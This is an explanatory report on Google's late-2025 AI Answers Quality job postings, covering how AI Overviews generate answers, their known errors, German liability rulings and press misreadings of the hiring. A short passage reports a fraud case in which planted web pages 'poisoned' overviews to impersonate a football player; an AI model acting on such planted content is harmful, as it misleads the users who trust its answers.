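# Google's hiring of engineers for AI Overviews answer quality, January 2026

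## What are AI Overviews, and who at Google works on their quality?

In early January 2026, the technology press reported that Google was recruiting software engineers for its AI Answers Quality team, which works on the AI-written answers in Google Search. Search Engine Roundtable published *Google Hiring AI Answers & Search Quality Software Engineer* (2026) on 6 January. Three days later, Tech Newsday's *Google hires engineers to fact-check its AI search answers* (2026) described the job listing as Google "conceding" that its answers were still not reliable enough. That interpretation is why a routine job advert became news, though the listing contains no such concession.

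### What a searcher sees

An AI Overview is a written summary, with links to web pages, that Google places at or near the top of some search results pages. For most of its history, Google answered a query with a ranked list of links, and the user read the titles and short extracts, picked a page, and decided whether to trust it. Users often see only the opening lines of an overview and have to click "Show more" for the rest, though Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported at the end of August that some overviews now open fully expanded on desktop computers.

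Users cannot turn AI Overviews off. Google describes them as a core part of Search on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. It offers only a "Web" filter, which users have to select after each search and which reduces the results page to plain text links.

The closest earlier feature is the featured snippet, a box with a passage copied word for word from one web page. Google extracts a snippet but generates an overview, usually from several pages, according to an August 2026 explainer in PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. A reader who doubts a snippet can open its source page and find the same words there. The sentences of an overview are new, and it's quite possible that no person ever wrote or approved them. A Munich court relied on this difference in May 2026 when it held Google directly liable for a defamatory overview. It reasoned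 that whoever operates a system that generates new text is an author, not an intermediary.

AI Mode is Google Search's conversational mode. The whole response is AI-written prose with supporting links, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Rijo's *Explaining AI Mode* (2026) places it in its own tab, next to Images, Videos and Shopping. Google launched it in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment for paying subscribers. In an example from Google's launch document, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a user asks for a comparison of cats and dogs, then types "Which one lives longer?", and the answer is still about cats and dogs. In the same document, Google said it expected AI Mode to answer far more queries than AI Overviews did, and harder ones, and warned that the two could give different responses and links for the same query because AI Mode used more advanced models.

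Google has since brought AI Overviews and AI Mode closer together. In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that users worldwide could type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with their context intact. By July, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), was describing the two as "one seamless Search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In late November, Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a toggle between the ordinary and conversational interfaces, which reminded Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, of a design Yahoo had announced the same month. If an overview's context carries over into AI Mode, its mistakes presumably can too.

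### From a query to a written answer

Both products run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on a large amount of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Google's LLMs are called Gemini. An LLM working alone answers from patterns it learned in training, without consulting any documents. If its training covered a subject thinly, it tends to produce a fluent sentence anyway. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources.

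Google's main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for a question and the language model writes the answer from them. The purpose is grounding, meaning that a retrieved source supports each statement in the answer.

When someone types, for example, "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge", Google's search engine ranks web pages as it always has. The top results might be a food-safety agency's advice page, a supermarket's storage guide and a recipe blog. Google sends extracts from these pages to its Gemini model along with the question. The model may also run a few related searches, perhaps on freezing or reheating rice, which Google calls query fan-out. It then writes a short answer, such as "cool the rice quickly, keep it covered, eat it within a day or so", and attaches links to pages that support it. This sequence follows a Google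 document of November 2026, quoted at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026).

Retrieval helps because it makes the model depend less on half-learned patterns. When the text given to the model includes the storage time for rice, the most likely continuation is that time. The system can also use facts newer than the model's training, and the links give sceptical readers sources to check.

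The rice query shows how errors still get into overviews. The pages may be wrong. If the recipe blog gives ten days and ranks well, the model can accurately repeat that wrong figure. In 2025 Google acknowledged a version of this problem, which it called "data voids", where the web may have little good material for an uncommon or nonsensical search and poor material surfaces instead. Even with good pages, the model may misread them. The agency's page might give one limit for the fridge and a much longer one for the freezer, and the overview might apply the freezer's limit to the fridge. Or the model may add a claim that appears on none of the pages, such as a reassurance that rice is safe as long as it smells fine, which would look just like the properly sourced sentences around it.

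People use the word "hallucination" inconsistently for these cases. All of them count in the broad sense defined above, but Google uses the word more narrowly. In its 2025 document, it applied the word to a model that confidently presents inaccurate information, and it mentioned misread web pages as a separate kind of failure. This narrow sense helps explain how Google could write there that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way other LLM products might, while warning on its help page that they "can and will make mistakes". Both statements can be true, though the distinction matters little to a user who gets a wrong answer.

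In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split overviews collected in March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. They found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases the retrieved text did not address the claim, and less often it contradicted it. An unsupported claim may still be true, so 11.0% is not an error rate. The researchers also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the claims matched them. This suggests that citing better pages would help with errors that come from a poor source, such as the recipe blog's ten days, but would do little about claims that don't match their source, such as the freezer limit or the reassuring smell.

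### How many people read them

According to Google's most recent figures, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) adds that Google did not disclose how far the two audiences overlap, so outsiders can't calculate the combined audience. Pichai (2026) gave the same two figures in May in *I/O 2026*. In July 2025, about half a year before the hiring made news, Google reported 2 billion monthly users for AI Overviews.

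People choose to open a chatbot, but they see AI Overviews because they searched for something, and Xu and colleagues point out that many of them may not realize a machine wrote the answer. Young people are a large part of this audience. *Google Search*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, reports that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results.

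Using AI Mode is closer to a deliberate choice, and it accounts for a smaller share of searches. That share was 6.8% in October 2026, according to data from the web-analytics company Similarweb cited in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports that Pichai said AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones.

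How often people see an AI Overview depends a lot on how they phrase their searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for all other queries. The researchers suspect that people who search in full questions, and therefore see more overviews, are often less experienced searchers.

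The links under an overview protect readers only if they open them, and most readers don't. In a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches from March 2025, users clicked a conventional result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one, EconoTimes reports. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because the queries that produce them may need fewer clicks anyway. PPC Land describes a randomized experiment that avoids this problem, with 1,065 users of desktop Chrome. Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%, while users reported no measurable change in satisfaction.

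Google mostly argues that people search more when they get overviews, and that the remaining clicks are better because users stay longer on the pages they reach. This may be a fair answer to publishers worried about traffic, but it does little to address accuracy. Someone who reads the wrong storage time for rice in an overview and closes the tab never sees the right one on the agency's page, and has no sign that this answer was less reliable than earlier ones.

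### Who shares the work

Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers Quality* (2025), the job advert that the press picked up, gives the fullest description of the team. The team's task is to "deliver AI Overviews to users' hard and complicated queries", both on the search results page and in AI Mode. Google's *Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers*, an advert for a more junior role, describes the same team in the same terms.

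These engineers work on the system that produces the answers, and they study individual bad responses to find faults that affect many queries at once. They do not check answers one at a time. Common Sense Media cites an estimate of 14 billion Google queries a day. If the 13.7% rate from the study of trending queries held for all of them, Google would be writing nearly two billion overviews daily. The true number could be much higher or lower, because trending American queries are not typical of the world's searches, but any plausible number would be too many for human fact-checkers.

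They do this, according to the senior advert, in "close partnership" with Search Quality engineers, Google DeepMind, Product and UX. Google does not say there who does what, but its other documents allow a reasonable guess. Google has built its AI answers on its ordinary ranking and quality systems, so a recipe blog that ranks too high is at least partly a matter for the Search Quality engineers. DeepMind is Google's AI research laboratory. Its researchers helped with a form of training for AI Mode that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and supported by its inputs. This training is aimed at faults like the invented reassurance about smell. Product staff normally decide what a feature should do and when to release it. UX (user experience) staff design what people see, which affects whether readers notice the links.

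At least one Google team besides AI Answers Quality works on accuracy. In a later advert, *Senior Software Engineering Manager, Search AI Quality and Protections*, Google makes a team called Search Intelligence Trust responsible for the "integrity and reliability" of AI Overviews, AI Mode and classic search ranking.

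## What false answers had AI Overviews given?

By January 2026, Google had been dealing with false AI Overviews for more than a year and a half. The early errors were absurd and easy to spot, but those in the news around the time of the hiring story concerned a company's valuation and blood test results, where readers had little chance of noticing the mistakes.

### Rocks and glue, May 2024

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within a couple of weeks users were posting screenshots of ridiculous answers. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* cites advice to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese on and to eat one rock a day for the nutrients, as well as a claim that elephants have two feet. GZERO's reporter got an overview saying that dogs had played in the National Football League. Google called the answers isolated incidents and told the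 BBC that the vast majority of overviews were high quality.

In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, the software developer Willison (2024) attributed some of the false answers to the gullibility of LLMs in general. Google's LLM had picked up ideas from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and jokes from the forum site Reddit. Willison had also heard that LLM companies internally use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is that somebody takes an embarrassing screenshot.

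Liz Reid, Google's new head of Search, explained the errors at the end of the month in a blog post titled *AI Overviews*. She wrote that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly anyone had written seriously about it. This lack of serious content is a clear example of a "data void". Google's system found a satirical article on the question, which a geological software company had republished on its website, then based an overview on it and linked to the page. The answer about glue came from a discussion forum. In a small number of other cases, the system had misread the language on a web page.

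Reid also said that widely circulated screenshots of overviews on leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression were fake. This is a reason for some caution about any single screenshot, including later ones.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It got better at recognising nonsensical queries, cut back on satire and humour as sources, and limited the use of forum posts and similar material where it could mislead. It also restricted AI Overviews for kinds of query where they had not proved helpful, and further refined when they appear for health queries, where Reid said the company already had "strong guardrails". Reid said Google's general policy is to look for changes that improve broad sets of queries, including new ones, rather than to fix queries one at a time.

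The one figure Reid gave was that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Those policies cover content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise violative. A false statement about elephants' feet would presumably not violate them, so the figure can't serve as an error rate. On accuracy, Reid wrote only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in Google's tests, and gave no percentage for either.

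AI Overviews have improved since giving those answers. Even Tech Newsday, in its critical article on the hiring, acknowledged that they had become more coherent and less obviously flawed. But this also means readers have fewer obvious flaws to warn them that an answer may be wrong.

### One startup, two valuations

Tech Newsday gave the example of a startup that Google's AI valued at $4 million in reply to one query and at more than $70 million in reply to another. Neither figure appeared in the pages that Google had linked as sources.

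Tech Newsday names neither the company nor the two queries, so nobody can repeat the test. The example probably came from the computer-security news site BleepingComputer, which the Kazakh news outlet El.kz credits for the story about the job listing. It is best treated as one reporter's test, which shows that this kind of error could happen but not how often it did. The unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues later counted suggest that it was not an isolated error.

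Startup valuations can jump between funding rounds, so both figures may have been right at some point, but the links didn't help readers check. Google advises users on its help page to ask several versions of a question "to get the best answers". Anyone who did so here would have had two unsupported numbers and no way to choose between them, though that was still better than asking once and believing the $4 million.

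### The Guardian's health investigation

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into health advice in AI Overviews. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) logged it under that date in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, in an entry titled *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). Two of the Guardian's examples got most of the attention.

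One false answer concerned liver blood tests. The Guardian's reporters asked Google for the normal range and got an overview full of numbers, with little context and no allowance for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, all of which can affect what counts as normal. As Sify summarised the finding, people with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude that they were healthy. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, also objected that the overviews did not warn that some people with serious liver disease have normal test results, a problem that better numbers would not have solved.

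In the other example, AI Overviews advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the Guardian that this was the opposite of the standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). These patients often struggle to keep their weight up, and those who lose too much may be too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. The error is particularly hard for a layperson to catch because low-fat eating sounds sensible to most people.

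By 11 January, when the Guardian published a follow-up, Google had stopped showing overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Slightly different wordings still produced one, including "lft reference range", where "lft" is short for liver function test. Google said it did not comment on individual removals.

Google defended the answers. It initially told the Guardian that many of the examples it received were incomplete screenshots, but that as far as it could judge, the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It maintained that the vast majority of overviews were factual and helpful. After the removals, it said its team of clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites.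 Google also said that where overviews missed some context, it worked on broad improvements and took action under its policies where appropriate. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* reports critics' reply that errors in health summaries have graver consequences than other errors, especially because Google dominates search.

Google and its critics could both be right about the liver tests. Every number in the list may have matched a reputable page, and the list could still mislead a patient to whom those numbers did not apply. That defence is much weaker for the pancreatic cancer advice, which specialists called wrong outright. Google also limited its defence to "many instances" and did not say publicly which answers fell outside it.

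The removals are hard to reconcile with the policy that Reid had described in 2024. The overview disappeared for two exact phrases but remained for a close variant, which looks a lot like Google fixing single queries. Google may also have been working on something broader, and outsiders can't see which mechanism removed a given overview. But the British Liver Trust worried that Google could switch off one search result at a time without fixing the larger problem with health answers.

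Soon after the Guardian's investigation, Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* asked Google whether people should trust AI Overviews on health, and the resulting overview cited the investigation's findings.

### Where each kind of error comes from

These wrong answers are different engineering problems because they point to faults in different steps of Google's system.

In the rocks and glue answers, the model accurately repeated a bad source, so the rock answer would have passed a sentence-by-sentence check against the linked page. This kind of failure points to two earlier steps. One is retrieval, where the system should have ranked satire and forum jokes lower or left them out. The other is triggering, the decision whether to show an overview, since it is better not to show one when a query has no good pages to draw on. Most of the fixes Reid listed belong to one of these two steps.

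People can also exploit this weakness deliberately by publishing false pages for the system to find. Harrison Dupré's *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (September 2026) reports an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly used "poisoned" overviews to pose as a professional American football player. He and a partner are accused of taking $1.3 million from dozens of women. A satire filter would not catch this kind of deception, because a planted page can look serious.

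The startup valuations did not appear in the linked sources, which suggests an error in the writing step. The model may have filled a gap with a plausible number. It may also have taken the number from a page that the system retrieved but did not link, in which case the fault lies with the step that attaches links. Comparing the sentence with the linked pages would have exposed the problem in either case, so this kind of failure is, in principle, the easiest to address.

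The difference between the two valuations is a separate fault. Rewording a query can change the related searches in the query fan-out, so the model draws on different pages and writes a different answer. The model can also give different answers from the same pages. Ordinary search results change with the wording too, but a list of links lets the reader see that sources disagree, whereas an overview usually states one figure confidently. Google would have to compare answers across queries to catch the inconsistency, because checking each answer against its own sources wouldn't reveal it.

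The liver test ranges are probably the hardest case, because a check for unsupported claims would find nothing if the figures were true and the sources good. The problem was what the overview left out, either because the model dropped conditions on the page or because the page was written for readers who had a doctor to consult. An engineer could change the writing step so that the overview keeps age and sex with the numbers, or could argue that some medical questions have no safe short answer and shouldn't trigger an overview. Google in effect took the second approach when it removed overviews for two phrases.

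The published accounts of the pancreatic cancer advice don't settle which step failed there.

### The German court cases

A false answer about a company can cause the kind of harm that courts are used to handling. In 2026, two German courts reached different conclusions about whether Google is responsible for the content of its overviews.

The Munich case began with a search on 20 January 2026 for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, and the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's own autocomplete suggested. The overview opened with "Yes". It said the shop was notorious for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name to cover its tracks. It also included advice for victims. A second search six days later produced a similar text, this time mentioning unexpected invoices after phone calls. The regional court's (*Landgericht*,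 LG) judgment, LG München I (2026), records that the first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies, one of which had a similar name.

Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this error entity conflation, in which true facts about one company turn into a false answer about another. The system retrieved a page about the wrong company, and the writing step then combined facts about the two companies into a claim that no linked page contained.

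The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February, by lawyer's letter and by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and newer versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other company. By then the dispute was headed for a hearing, held on 23 April.

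German law distinguishes two kinds of responsibility for an unlawful statement, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains. A direct interferer causes the harm itself. An indirect interferer only helps to spread what someone else has said, and is liable only after being notified of an obvious infringement. Courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers. Google argued that it was one too, because an overview only displays other people's information automatically. It added that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation, that unhappy customers had criticised the publisher on review sites and forums, and that the disputed text had since disappeared.

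On 28 May the court ruled that Google was a direct interferer. The overview was in Google's own words and had its own structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. Above all, it contained statements that were not in the linked pages. Only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the output.

The judges then explained why the usual protection for search engines did not apply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had justified that protection in 2018 on the grounds that the web is unusable without search engines, and that their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages and so can't investigate the claims on them. The Munich court found neither ground convincing for overviews. It reasoned that people can navigate the web with ordinary links, and that Google can compare its own text with its source pages without contacting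 anyone.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it mattered. A newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside would correct it, and an overview also makes sense on its own. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for it. The publisher also could not have sued the linked websites, since they had never made the false claims, so if Google were not liable, the publisher might have had no remedy.

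The court held that Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression, but that it weighs less here because an opinion produced by an algorithm is mainly part of Google's business and does not express anyone's conviction. It weighs even less when the opinion rests on false facts. Some reports overstated the ruling. Security Management, for example, wrote that AI-generated statements have no free-speech protection. The order is also only an interim injunction, with no damages. It forbids Google to repeat eight specific claims about the publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected a smaller part of the application and ordered the publisher and its subsidiary to pay a fifth of the court costs.

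The court did not require Google to vet every overview in advance, and was open to the idea that the duty to check begins only with a complaint. But it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, suggests that the court's position on complaints could matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. After a complaint, Google would have to compare the overview with its sources, which it had failed to do in this case.

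Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June. It said that the decision was not yet final and that the overwhelming majority of its overviews were accurate. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) points out that, in the same statement, Google repeated an argument the court had just dismissed, that people can dig deeper and verify. No outcome of an appeal has been reported.

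Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court instead sided with Google in LG Berlin II (2026). It rejected claims by a company from a perfume and cosmetics group that answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode about imitations of its fragrances breached trademark and competition law. According to Grünecker, the court reasoned that users understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites, and that Google only provides the technical framework.

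The two decisions are partly compatible, since the Berlin case was about whether Google was using trademarks in its own commercial communication and the Munich case was about a falsehood that no website had published. But the courts disagree on whether readers take an overview for Google's own statement. Grünecker finds Berlin's approach closer to European internet law's traditional distinction between publishers and intermediaries. In late October, Forrester counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, but the Berlin court did not treat them that way.

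## What did the job postings say, and did the errors prompt them?

Google's two postings for engineers on its AI Answers Quality team date from about 11 December 2025, three weeks before the Guardian published its health investigation. Of the false answers described so far, only those of May 2024 had certainly made the news by then. Most of the text in the postings is an ordinary software job description, and the few sentences specific to the team are about building and measuring answer systems.

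### Two jobs in Cambridge

Both jobs are in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The salary ranges exclude bonus and equity.

| | Senior Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers Quality | Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $166,000 to $244,000 | $141,000 to $202,000 |
| Required | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience; five years of Python programming; three years of testing, maintaining or launching software; one year of software design | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience; two years of Python programming, or one year with an advanced degree |
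| Preferred | Master's degree or PhD; five years with data structures and algorithms; one year with the programming languages Kotlin and C++; one year of technical leadership; work on accessible technologies | Master's degree or PhD; two years with data structures and algorithms; one year with Kotlin or C++; work on accessible technologies |

Neither posting requires experience in machine learning, which is a little odd for jobs that involve training LLMs. A July 2025 Google posting for another Cambridge job with the senior salary range, *Senior Software Engineer, Generative AI, Search Intelligence*, requires three years' work on machine-learning infrastructure. The AI Answers jobs may be broader, since Google describes most of the team's projects as "full-stack" work, meaning one engineer may work on everything from the servers to what the user sees. Google doesn't ask for a background in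 medicine, journalism or fact-checking either.

The two postings set out much the same goals. Google wants the team to satisfy users' information needs "on anything they ask", to show several perspectives when a question is ambiguous, and to experiment with "bold new experiences". In the senior posting, Google also promises nuanced answers when simple ones aren't enough.

In the junior posting, Google writes that the team tries to give "factual, helpful, and nuanced" answers "while connecting users to the best content on the web". Some answers may be lists, images or videos. "Factual" is the only explicit reference in either posting to whether answers are true. "Accuracy" appears once, in the senior posting, in a sentence about reviewing other engineers' code.

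Three duties specific to AI answers appear in both postings, in nearly the same words:

- Generate "safe and helpful content" for the search results page. Engineers do this with Google's existing signals, by building new signals, and by training the LLMs. A signal is a measured property of a page, query or answer that Google's systems use in a decision.
- Improve the AI features on that page. The work ranges from fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the behaviour Google wants, to triggering, or whether to show a summary at all.
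- Improve measurements and run live experiments, which show a changed system to some real users and compare them with the rest. Engineers also have to make sure that launched changes keep working, and guard against regressions, where something that used to work gets worse.

The senior engineer also investigates responses to find out "what went wrong" and how to improve quality "on a systematic level", and builds and improves autoraters, which are models that score answers in place of a human rater. The senior posting lists RAG and signal creation among the team's projects, and Google DeepMind as a partner. The junior posting doesn't mention RAG, autoraters or DeepMind.

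Junior engineers probably work with RAG and autoraters too, since both postings are for the same team and have the same date on the same job board. Google may have written a fuller description for the senior job because a senior engineer is more likely to lead such projects.

### The text that Google reuses

Much of each posting comes from a template. Each description opens with a paragraph about engineers who "develop the next-generation technologies" that billions of people use, and a later paragraph begins "In Google Search, we're reimagining what it means to search for information". Both paragraphs also appear in Google's *Staff Software Engineer, Search*, an older posting for a general engineering leader that lists no duties specific to AI answers.

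The "reimagining" paragraph appears in Google's postings for almost any engineering job in Search, but the press quoted it as though Google had written it for this one. Tech Newsday introduced it with "Google frames the role as part of a broader reinvention of search", and quoted nothing else from the posting. El.kz also gave it as Google's explanation of the hiring.

Some of the duties are standard too. Google's April 2025 posting for a *Senior Software Engineer, Full Stack, Search* in Cambridge includes the senior job's duties to write, test and review code. It also includes the junior job's duty to "triage product or system issues" by analysing their sources and their effect on "quality". That duty is a stock sentence about technical faults, and it goes on to mention hardware and networks, though in a posting by an answer quality team it could seem to be about bad answers.

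The pay was also ordinary, so if Google was hiring in alarm, it didn't offer more money to get people quickly. The senior AI Answers job had the same pay range as the April job. The junior one had the same range as Google's *Software Engineer, Search AI, Search Quality* (2025), posted on 22 December for another Search team in California.

### When Google posted them

The dates come from job boards, which copy vacancies from employers. The AnitaB.org Talent Network, a board for women in technology, dates both postings to 11 December 2025. Teal, another job site, shows only how long ago a job was posted. A copy of its page saved on 23 December lists the junior job as posted 12 days earlier, which also gives 11 December, but a copy from 18 December lists it as posted four days earlier, which gives 14 December.

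Other job boards are less helpful. Jobright lists Google as having posted the senior job "4 hours ago" and the junior one "15 hours ago", but these figures don't show when the jobs were posted unless we know what time they were counted back from.

Even when a job board gives an exact date, Google may have first posted the job earlier. A Massachusetts job board lists Google's *Senior Staff Software Engineer, GenAI Quality, Search* (2026) twice, dated 3 March and 13 March. Both listings have the same experience requirements, but the salary range rises from $248,000–$349,000 in the first to $262,000–$365,000 in the second. The second listing could be a separate vacancy, but more likely Google revised the posting and the board gave it a new date.

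A job board's date could be wrong by several days, and the AI Answers postings may be older than 11 December if that date records a re-posting. Neither problem supports the theory that Google was reacting to the Guardian's article of 2 January. A re-posting would mean that the vacancies first appeared even longer before the article. For the junior job, the copy saved on 18 December shows that the posting was public 15 days before the article, whatever date the board gives.

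The evidence for the senior job, which the press wrote about, is weaker because it rests mainly on the AnitaB.org date. A job board could in principle keep an old date on text that the employer later changed, though the duties listed there match word for word those the press copied in January. The junior posting has the same date and very similar text, which also makes it likely that the two went up together.

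Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so Google knew about the Guardian's examples before the public did. Those examples could have prompted the postings only if the Guardian contacted Google before 11 December and Google then approved two jobs and wrote the adverts in the time left. This isn't impossible, but nothing suggests that it happened.

### How a vacancy became an admission

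The earliest known report is Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hiring AI Answers & Search Quality Software Engineer* (2026), published on 6 January. It credited the find to Gagan Ghotra and copied all five of the senior job's duties. It described the listing as new, although the listing was almost four weeks old. Its only interpretation was "I guess Google wants to work more on its AI Answer quality?"

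Search Engine Roundtable covers Google vacancies fairly often, so an article there does not suggest that a vacancy is unusual. Its archive includes a November 2021 item about a job fighting search spam and a September 2025 item about an anti-scraping job.

The story grew when BleepingComputer covered it under the headline *Google Search AI hallucinations push Google to hire "AI Answers Quality" engineers*, which a user called themachinestops shared on the discussion site Lemmy. BleepingComputer had published its story by about 8 January, since it is cited in an update to Illusioncloud's blog post *Understanding AI Hallucinations in Google Search* timed at 03:11 Central European Time on the 9th. Tech Newsday published its article on the 9th. Within three days, coverage had gone from guessing that Google wanted to work more on quality to reporting that Google was "conceding" its answers were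 unreliable.

Tech Newsday and El.kz both reported that Google was hiring engineers to "verify" AI answers, and Tech Newsday's headline called this fact-checking. The word "verify" appears in neither job posting and probably comes from BleepingComputer, which El.kz cites. Readers understandably pictured people checking answers one by one. In a popular reply on Lemmy, one user joked that companies fire humans to prop up AI and then need humans to double-check it.

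The idea has some basis, since the senior engineer does have to investigate responses that went wrong. But this happens after the system has produced the answer, and the purpose differs from a fact-checker's. If an overview gave the freezer's time limit for rice in the fridge, a fact-checker would correct that overview. An engineer in this job would try to find out why the model confused the two limits, look for a change that stops it doing so with other foods, and run an experiment to test it. "Hiring engineers to improve the accuracy of AI answers" would have been a fair summary, though slightly narrow, since the postings also cover ambiguous questions, new formats and triggering.

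El.kz was wrong to report that Google had now indirectly acknowledged for the first time that AI Overviews needed improvement. Google had publicly explained the answers about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza more than a year and a half earlier, in May 2024, and Android Authority's *AI Overviews fiasco* (2024) reported at the time that the company acknowledged some genuine errors.

Tech Newsday was more careful on this point. It wrote that Google had "never formally labeled AI Overviews as unreliable" and called the posting the clearest signal yet that Google's own teams recognised "quality gaps". The first claim is defensible, because admitting particular errors is different from calling the product unreliable. But it is hard to accept that the posting was the clearest signal, because a public account of what went wrong, with examples of the fixes, is much clearer than a job advert.

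A vacancy for quality work is weak evidence of a crisis. Google also has engineers who work on the quality of its ordinary search results, and it would need them even if those results were excellent, because the web and people's questions keep changing. The senior posting implies that some responses go wrong, but it doesn't indicate how many do or whether the number was rising.

None of Search Engine Roundtable, Tech Newsday and El.kz explicitly said that the health investigation led to the hiring. But Tech Newsday mentioned the "newly posted" listing alongside "recent reporting" on bad health advice without dating either, so a reader could easily have concluded that one caused the other. The job was advertised in December, and the health reporting was published in January. The case that the startup's two valuations prompted the hiring is just as weak, since Tech Newsday called them a "recent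 example" without giving a date.

### Why Google might have been hiring

Google does not appear to have explained the hiring. Search Engine Roundtable, Tech Newsday and El.kz quote the posting but no comment from the company about it. Any explanation is therefore inferred from the postings and from what else Google was doing at the time.

Earlier postings by the same team would show whether the December vacancies were a change, but none from before December 2025 has been found. This is weak evidence that the team was new, because job boards delete old vacancies and teams change their names.

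Google had been recruiting for similar work elsewhere. In May 2025 it advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer, ML, Search Intelligence*, to own technical components of AI Mode. In August it advertised for a *Technical Lead Software Engineer, LearnX Search, AI Overviews*, a New York job leading a team that makes educational AI Overviews. For that job, Google wanted an "applied AI/ML and quality lead".

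The most telling of these is Google's *Staff Software Engineer, Search Intelligence*, a job in Bengaluru, India, that was on a job board by October 2025. The engineer would build systems to measure and improve the answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, including their accuracy and safety, and would also define metrics and put safeguards in place. The posting addresses accuracy more directly than any of the Cambridge postings, and it appeared at least two months before the Guardian's article.

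Growth probably best explains the two Cambridge vacancies. AI Mode was still an experiment when Google described it in March 2025. By December it was one of the two places where the AI Answers Quality team's work appeared, and AI Overviews had passed 2 billion monthly users. More products and more users mean more engineering work, even if the share of wrong answers stays the same or falls.

The stated goals fit this explanation. In May 2024 Google responded to bad answers partly by restricting the queries that got an overview. In December 2025 it was looking for people to help answer "hard and complicated queries" and, eventually, "anything they ask". If Google had mainly been worried about embarrassing answers, it would more likely have advertised for help showing fewer overviews. The duties do include triggering, so Google hadn't given up on holding answers back, but the overall aim was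 to cover more questions. The Search Quality job that Google advertised on 22 December is consistent with that aim, since it was for a project to "overhaul the Google Search stack" so that LLMs and machine learning would be core components.

Ordinary turnover could also explain two vacancies, given the size of Google's search engineering organisation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hiring Search Intelligence Chief of Staff* (2026) reported on 7 January, the day after the senior engineering job became news, that Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of search engineering, was looking for a chief of staff at $214,000 to $302,000 to help run an engineering organisation of more than 2,000 people. The published description is about making decisions faster and keeping teams aligned. It doesn't mention the accuracy of answers, so the job has no direct bearing on answer quality.

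If 5% of the organisation's 2,000 people left or changed teams each year, Google would have about 100 places to fill, or roughly two a week. The 5% is only an illustration, and Google hasn't stated publicly whether AI Answers Quality belongs to this organisation. Still, Google's standard text tells applicants that they will have opportunities to switch teams, and every switch leaves a vacancy. The number of postings isn't a reliable measure of expansion either, because a company can hire several people through one posting.

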